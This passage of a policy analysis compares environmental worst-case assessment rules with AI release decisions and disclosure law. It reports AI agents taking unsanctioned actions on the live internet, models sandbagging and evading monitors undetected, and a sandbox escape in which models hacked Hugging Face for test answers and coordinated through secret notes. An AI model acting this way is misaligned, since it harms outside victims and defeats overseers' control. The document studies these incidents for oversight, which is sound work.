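The Zero Energy result helps mainly with the success rate, and only for similar networks. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of 3, the final estimate could be 81 times too high or too low. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a factor of about 9 would be more realistic. At that factor, the expected loss would lie roughly between $180 million and $14 billion. The lower figure is below the baseline, so it is uncertain even whether the loss would be above or below the baseline.

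The model is still useful, because it shows which missing number matters most and gives other analysts something specific to dispute. But it would be too imprecise to weigh benefits against catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act, where the answer may change if the probability of disaster triples. It could also hide the worst case in an average. A blackout costing $100 billion with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would add only $100 million to the expected annual loss, so the analyst should report the blackout separately.

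Slovic could fairly say in 1985 that nobody knew how to do a worst-case analysis. Researchers proposed a procedure for cyber risk in December 2025, but it is not necessarily "generally accepted", so a developer following the 1986 rule could decline to use it.

### What a prescribed attack would measure

A regulator could avoid estimating how many people would misuse the model by prescribing a single attack, much as the EPA prescribes the release from a chlorine tank. It would have to fix at least four things:

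1. how the attacker obtained the model, for example by stealing the weights and removing the safeguards;
2. the attacker's money and time;
3. the networks under attack and how actively people defend them;
4. the measure of harm, such as the number of networks the attacker takes over.

Suppose the regulator sets a budget of $1 million and a limit of 30 days. At the median cost on Zero Energy, the budget would pay for about 5,950 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, with about 127 copies working at once. The same money would buy about 2,330 runs of GPT-6 Astra. If 5% of runs succeeded against defended networks, the attacker would take over about 300 networks with the newer model and 117 with the older one. The 5% is invented, and a thief would pay for computers rather than OpenAI's service. Even so, the calculation shows how a lower price can increase the potential harm when the success rate stays the same.

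Two laboratories using these assumptions should get similar results, and neither would need to estimate the chance of theft. The results would help a regulator decide how well OpenAI must protect the weights. They would be less helpful in deciding whether to allow a public release with safeguards, because the scenario assumes that the attacker has already removed the safeguards. That decision would need a second scenario, in which a fixed team of skilled testers tries to misuse the public version.

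A prescribed attack would also become outdated quickly. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The worst-case assumptions the EPA set for chlorine in 1996 are still usable because chlorine has not become more toxic. Once every new model can complete a range, pass-or-fail results no longer show which model is more dangerous, although the time and cost of each run still may. The regulator would need the authority and staff to replace the range regularly.

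It would also miss anything it did not prescribe, such as an attack on a type of system outside the range. The fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, exposed the same weakness in the EPA's list of chemicals.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of 2025

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, its researchers carried out a worst-case analysis with a definite limit. They asked how dangerous an expert attacker could make the model through further training, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

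The researchers used a method they called malicious fine-tuning, training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two fields that worried them most. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while it learned. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

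They compared the resulting models with OpenAI's o3, whose weights were private, and with the leading open-weight models of the time, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated in both fields as below "High", the level beneath "Critical". Compared with the open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what attackers could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues said the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

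This design addresses the complaint that a worst case can always be made worse. The researchers limited the attacker to what a skilled team could do with the training methods available at the time, then measured the result without adding further misfortunes or estimating deaths. They also compared the release with the models attackers could already use, much like NEPA's comparison with taking no action.

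However, OpenAI chose the limit itself and had an interest in the answer. Attackers may find better training methods after a release, so the study's upper bound on the danger applies only to 2025. Its tests also measured skills rather than harm. Comparing each new model with its rivals can justify a long series of small increases in danger, because every release raises the baseline for the next comparison.

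The same method would give a very different answer for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute tested the model without its cyber safeguards, roughly as a thief or a user of published weights would have it, and the model took over the network without any malicious training. A study of whether to publish those weights could not conclude that the altered model stayed below the High level, because the unaltered model is already above it.

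Rivals' models may make it matter less whether OpenAI keeps the weights private or publishes them. The institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and its 2026 update found smaller gaps. It warned that open-weight developers might not match the most recent jumps as quickly. A worst-case analysis should at least state how soon OpenAI expects a comparable model to be available without such safeguards.

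### Losing control of a model

A model could also cause harm by acting against the wishes of the people running it, who might then be unable to stop it. Evidence of small-scale unauthorised action already exists. On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. An AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs (about 8%), according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

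The AI Security Institute said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It stressed that no model had escaped, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. It also said it had no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

Evaluators disagree about whether newer models are safer in this respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. But in the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results could be correct if the model behaves better in ordinary work and worse in the situations the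 institute created. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading of the 1978 rule, OpenAI would have to base its worst case on the more worrying result if that result was reasonable.

OpenAI would then have to decide how far to extend the worst-case scenario. The evidence supports a scenario in which a model breaks into an outside system without permission. One could infer a further scenario, in which the model disables its monitoring and copies itself beyond the company's control, from abilities that testers have seen separately. Beyond that, the outcome depends on how the model behaves and whether people can regain control. There is no fixed quantity, such as the contents of a tank or a ship's cargo, to limit the scenario, and OpenAI could say little about its probability except that it was unknown.

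Under the 1986 rule, an assessment of the release could report the unsanctioned actions and omit permanent loss of control, because no generally accepted method connects one to the other. Behavioural tests are also becoming less reliable. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. According to the safety summary that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Success on Zero Energy still proves that a model has the ability, since it cannot fake a break-in, but failure is weaker evidence because the model may be able to do more than it showed.

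Telling the model to evade the monitors is a kind of prescribed scenario. OpenAI assumed that the model was trying to avoid detection and tested whether the monitors would catch it, so OpenAI did not have to estimate how likely the model was to try. Besides the undetected underperformance, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes get past the monitors when told to carry out sabotage. A regulator could require every developer to run the same test and fix any weaknesses it revealed. But a model acting without instructions might use a different approach, so passing the test would not prove that the developer had control of the model.

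Some researchers want developers to combine such results in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) identifies four grounds for one: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it can be trusted despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. OpenAI cannot rely on the first ground for cyber harm because it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. It has to rely mostly on controls, and the monitoring results weaken the argument that those controls would work.

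If the developer cannot show that its monitors work, its safety case is incomplete and the release should wait, whereas under the 1986 rule the developer could explain the gap and proceed.

| | Cyberattacks with the model's help | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 rule | Describe a national disaster and indicate its likelihood in words | Describe the worst outcome the evidence supports, with no obvious place to stop |
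| 1986 rule | Report the risk of break-ins; the largest disasters may drop out | Report unsanctioned actions; permanent loss of control probably drops out |
| Prescribed scenario | Count the networks lost to an attacker with fixed resources | Test whether monitors catch a model told to evade them |

### Which of CEQ's objections still apply

CEQ's complaint that a worst case has no limit is stronger for software than it was for oil, because attackers can copy a model without using it up. The gpt-oss study overcame this problem by specifying the attacker's skills and methods, and a regulator could do the same for cyberattacks. The complaint is still mostly valid for loss of control, because the analyst would have to set a limit on what the model itself might do, and nobody knows what that limit is.

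The objection that there is no method now applies to only part of the analysis. Evaluators can measure whether a model breaks into a given network, and they can repeat the measurement. Estimates of how many attackers will use the model, and what damage they will do, still depend heavily on judgment. Two competent teams could differ by a factor of 9 on the invented figures above without either making an obvious mistake. For loss of control, Slovic's criticism applies almost as well as it did in 1985.

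The weakest objection is that the analysis would take too much time and money. The Forest Service needed years to reassess its herbicides, while a run on Zero Energy usually costs a few hundred dollars or less. Building the range took five months, but the institute could use it for several models. Testing very long attacks would take a long time, and so would lawsuits over whether an analysis was good enough. Such lawsuits were a large part of CEQ's complaint, but the delay they would cause here depends on whether the statute lets opponents sue.

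CEQ also objected to analysing harms without credible evidence. That objection does not apply to AI-assisted break-ins, but it does apply to a precise probability of losing control of a model, which would be largely invented. Still, the unsanctioned actions of July 2026 are credible evidence that models sometimes exceed their instructions, and OpenAI's own tests show that its monitors can miss things. A developer could describe in words how those two problems might combine, as Rosenbaum suggested for the untested radiation from a power line, without claiming to know the odds.

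## Whether assessment and disclosure have changed AI release decisions

The two best-documented cases in which testing changed the release of a frontier model both come from Anthropic. In May 2025 the company applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had a dangerous ability. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it had found a dangerous ability in that model. No law appears to have required either decision.

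### Claude Opus 4: acting on a gap in knowledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published framework for managing catastrophic risk, set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that a model needed stronger protection if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

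Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger protection, but it could not conclude the same about Opus 4. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the worry was that the model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could. He said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that "we can't rule it out".

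Anthropic added filters that block dangerous weapons-related requests and answers, and began paying people to report ways around them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store them. Because the files are so large, this gives the company more time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying one terabyte would take about 28 hours.

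Anthropic's policy went further than either NEPA rule on missing information because it put the burden on the company to show that the model was safe enough for ordinary safeguards. Under the 1978 rule, Anthropic could have described the worst case and released the model unchanged. But as with the Methow Valley resort, the assessment changed the terms of approval without preventing it.

Anthropic probably released the model with the safeguards because of company policy, since the European Union's duties for new models began three months later and California's SB 53 took effect the following January. The commercial reasons against using the safeguards were weak, because Anthropic had started preparing them before it needed them, and using them let it release the model without first settling how dangerous it was. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article published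 on the day of the release, argued that the company was weakening its promises at the same time.

### Claude Mythos Preview: acting on a finding

Claude Mythos Preview's system card, the report that developers publish about a new model, gives Anthropic's reasons for withholding the model. Early in training, the company saw signs of unusually strong abilities. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours to check a model's alignment before letting staff use the model widely, and it gave them an early version on 24 February 2026. Further tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic then released it only to a few partners, mainly for cyber defence.

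A footnote in the system card states that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The formal assessment had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The tests changed the release without going through the policy that was supposed to turn test results into decisions. A law that only required developers to follow their own frameworks would therefore have allowed a general release.

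SB 53 was in force by then but did not prohibit the release. Government pressure is harder to rule out because government organisations had tested the model, although the executive order on early access came two months later. The system card attributes the decision to the company's own findings. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, but it also avoided being known as the company whose product broke into people's browsers, so caution and self-interest may both have favoured the restriction.

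In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz compares the decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, a far weaker language model. OpenAI held GPT-2 back on general principle because it did not know what the model might do, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Anthropic, by contrast, had a specific list of things that attackers could do with Mythos.

According to mythos.one, an unofficial site about the model, the restriction lasted only about two months, until a version called Claude Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to an older model, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for a later version, still warns that making such capable models generally available carries risks.

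### Other changes of plan

Four other decisions from 2025 and 2026 have a documented link to an assessment, an incident or official pressure. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes one not yet covered here. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its sandbox, a test environment closed off from the internet, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

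| Decision | What prompted it | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous ability | Company policy |
| Publication of the gpt-oss weights, August 2025 | OpenAI's worst-case study found little added danger | Company choice, which the study supported |
| Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tests found strong hacking abilities | Company judgement, outside its written policy |
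| Limited first release of GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | A request from the US government | Government pressure |
| Pause of an unreleased OpenAI model, disclosed July 2026 | The model escaped its sandbox | Company response to an incident |
| Delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, November 2026 | The company wanted more time for alignment and security | Company choice |

A legal duty to publish is not the likely main cause of the change in any of the six cases. Publication may still have had some influence. Anthropic, for example, may have applied its policy to Opus 4 more strictly because anyone could read the policy and notice a breach. But the changes came from what staff learned, or from officials with private access, before the public could read an assessment.

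The list also over-represents companies that explain their decisions. A developer leaves no record if it quietly drops a model after a bad test or ignores the result. In most of the listed cases, only the company that made the decision has given an account of its motive.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a promise

SB 53 makes a developer's published framework enforceable. The first public test of this followed OpenAI's release in February 2026 of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said the framework required safeguards at that risk level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding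 its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

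Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It also said OpenAI should have resolved any doubt about the rule before the release.

In these two cases, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could measure the ability that its framework made decisive. Anthropic treated the uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards, while OpenAI treated the absence of proof, together with its experts' judgement, as a reason to leave them out. A law that makes companies follow their frameworks will produce both results unless it also specifies what a developer must do when a test is inconclusive, which SB 53 does not.

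The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the state examined the complaint and rejected it or never examined it.

### An attack that the law did not cover

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their sandbox to the outside. They moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently in search of the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board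 where agents left each other secret notes, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and largely excludes what happens during a safety evaluation. At a hearing in the state assembly on 10 August, a senior official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

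The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in and OpenAI then said that its models were responsible. OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. Their report covered the agents in detail but included almost nothing about the company's decisions, which a release assessment would most need to explain.

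Legal compulsion produced more disclosure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company stonewalled, answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

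The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that models were tested under strict control and constant oversight. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state wants money and a court order to stop the risky testing. OpenAI answered that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled yet, but the case shows one way disclosure can matter without a special AI statute, since the state can compare a company's public description of its safeguards with what happened.

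Foreign governments can have even less warning. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September, at least nine weeks later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). SB 53 allows 15 days to report the incidents it covers, but the report would go to California, not Australia. If OpenAI knew of the breach at once, the delay is evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure. But OpenAI may have taken weeks to notice, which would point to a failure of monitoring that a shorter legal deadline would not have helped much. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, days afterwards.

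### Promises that change

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy it had applied to Opus 4. The new version dropped part of the policy's substantive duty, the company's unilateral commitments to pause. Critics were still citing that decision in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The new version also added a procedural duty, since the company must now regularly publish an overall assessment of risk, according to its system card for Mythos.

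The AI Safety Index, a regular assessment by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger limits, according to KQED. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 shows that a company can still pause without having promised to, but nobody outside the company could have relied on it doing so.

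SB 53 probably did little to hold Anthropic to its old promise. The company calls the RSP voluntary and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. This arrangement lets a developer make ambitious commitments without putting them in the document that is legally enforceable.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across the published versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who must act, what triggers the duty or how strongly the text binds the company. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

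Developers failed to identify 64% of material changes to their commitments. The figure was 30% under a more lenient standard, which accepted an account that mentioned the type of commitment without saying how it had changed. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no account of its four revisions.

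The exact percentages depend on many judgements about wording. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Repeated runs of the AI system mostly matched, but no second person coded the changes independently. A change that weakened a commitment in one way and strengthened it in another counted as a weakening, which raises that share somewhat. The sample also includes changes from before the laws took effect, so the results do not measure compliance with them.

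Zhu proposes a duty to list every changed commitment, because the justification that California requires for a revised framework explains why the document changed but can leave out what changed. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of each RSP revision since version 2.2, and the one that Zhu checked fully showed all five material changes. The company's record on its legal framework is weaker, because it publishes a list of changes for four versions but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody can check the list against them.

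Full disclosure did not save the promise to pause. The marked-up copy let anyone see it go, and Anthropic dropped it anyway.

### What the transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of openness in the AI industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of a model's training data to its effects after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and researchers gathered the information for the other six. The researchers let companies clarify their practices before finalizing the scores.

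| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | About 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 (IBM) |

xAI and Midjourney scored lowest in 2025, with 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Anthropic lost 5 points and OpenAI lost 14.

Part of the fall in scores comes from changes in how they were measured. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. Mistral had also written its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which could account for some of its 37-point drop. But Anthropic stopped writing its own report too and lost only 5 points, so changes in method do not explain everything. In some cases, companies withheld information they had published before.

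The rise in 2024 is evidence that a public ranking can increase disclosure. The researchers asked companies to submit reports that year, and the companies released new information relevant to about 17 indicators each, on average. The effect did not last, at least on the revised scale. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores now depend mainly on how much a company cares about transparency, not on pressures across the industry. The five large American developers in the industry's Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle, as if each wanted to avoid a very low rank but saw no reward for a high one.

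The documents that accompany new models often lack details needed for a release assessment. Most companies publish the results of risk tests, but they often describe the methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

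Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the index than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The index also measures what companies publish, not what they do, so a company could score highly and still release a dangerous model.

### Evidence for later rules, or a substitute for them?

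Supporters of disclosure argue that legislators need to know about risks to write good rules for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 developers' frameworks, argues that public assessment helps regulators find gaps that need further regulation and helps investors judge a company's exposure to risk. Public assessment can also show that a safeguard is feasible, because companies can't easily call a practice impossible when a rival already follows it. Governor Newsom's office likewise defended SB 53, telling Mission Local that the state could update the law as threats changed.

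Events after the Hugging Face attack partly support this. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed California's stricter SB 1047 in 2024, called on the state to strengthen SB 53. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, and 19 other organisations cited the summer's incidents when they asked the Senate for binding rules. People outside the companies could make these demands because they knew what had happened.

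The signers, who include consumer groups as well as AI safety organisations, nevertheless think disclosure alone is not enough. They say that companies have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that neither legislators nor the public can tell whether developers follow even their own commitments. They add that companies set the limits of voluntary transparency. The terms OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research are an example.

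The history of the attack supports the critics on one point, because the disclosures that built support for stronger rules did not come from the disclosure law. They came from a victim, a company under scrutiny, outside researchers and later a subpoena. A law requiring a report of every sandbox escape might have alerted the state to the irregular activity in May, two months before the attack. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and Calvin said its compulsory audits could have helped prevent such losses of control. Neither claim can be tested now. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought regulating only the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security.

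Assessment would still be necessary under binding standards. A regulator that wanted to forbid the release of models with long-range autonomy would have lacked a reliable test for it, as OpenAI did. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest where regulators do not yet know enough to write a rule, and weakest where they know what safeguard they want and a company has not adopted it.

### Separating disclosure from other pressures

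None of this evidence can show how much the disclosure laws changed releases. By the start of December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, and it covers only a handful of developers. These are the largest and most closely watched in the industry, so smaller developers are a poor comparison group.

Researchers could learn little about a disclosure law's effect just by counting the releases that developers restrict or delay each year. In a made-up example, the covered developers make 15 major releases a year and would restrict or delay 10% of them without any law. They would still restrict or delay three or more in about 18% of years, by chance. If a disclosure law tripled the rate to 30%, they would restrict or delay three or fewer in about 30% of years. A researcher who saw exactly three in a year could not tell whether the law had worked.

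OpenAI faced other pressures at the same time. The Federal Trade Commission was expanding an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers while companies adopted a self-regulatory framework from the White House, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A year earlier, Bonta had used his power over OpenAI's corporate restructuring to obtain concessions on safety, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). If OpenAI released its next model more cautiously, any of these pressures could be the reason.

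The most useful missing data are dated records of decisions. To create them, a developer would file its planned release date, level of access and safeguards with the regulator before assessing a model, then file the final plan with reasons for each difference. These records would show how the assessment changed the plan, including changes made before anything becomes public, which studies of NEPA largely miss. A developer could make the assessment look more effective than it was by filing a reckless first plan, so the regulator would need to check that plan against internal documents.

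A regulator could test the effect of publication separately by requiring the same full assessment for every release and randomly choosing which assessments to publish immediately and which to publish six months later. The trial would exclude urgent safety information. If companies improved their safeguards more after immediate publication, readers probably caused the difference. Companies would have to learn which group a release was in before finalizing its safeguards. With 15 releases a year, the trial might need several years to give a clear answer.

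Researchers would also need outcomes that developers do not report themselves, like the water measurements in the fracking study. Break-ins that victims detect could be one such outcome. California's figures will be less useful. From January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, the state must publish annual reports on critical safety incidents and whistleblower disclosures, but the information will be anonymous and aggregated, so nobody could match an incident to a company's published assessment. The state could also report zero incidents when something had gone wrong, because SB 53's definition left out the Hugging Face attack.
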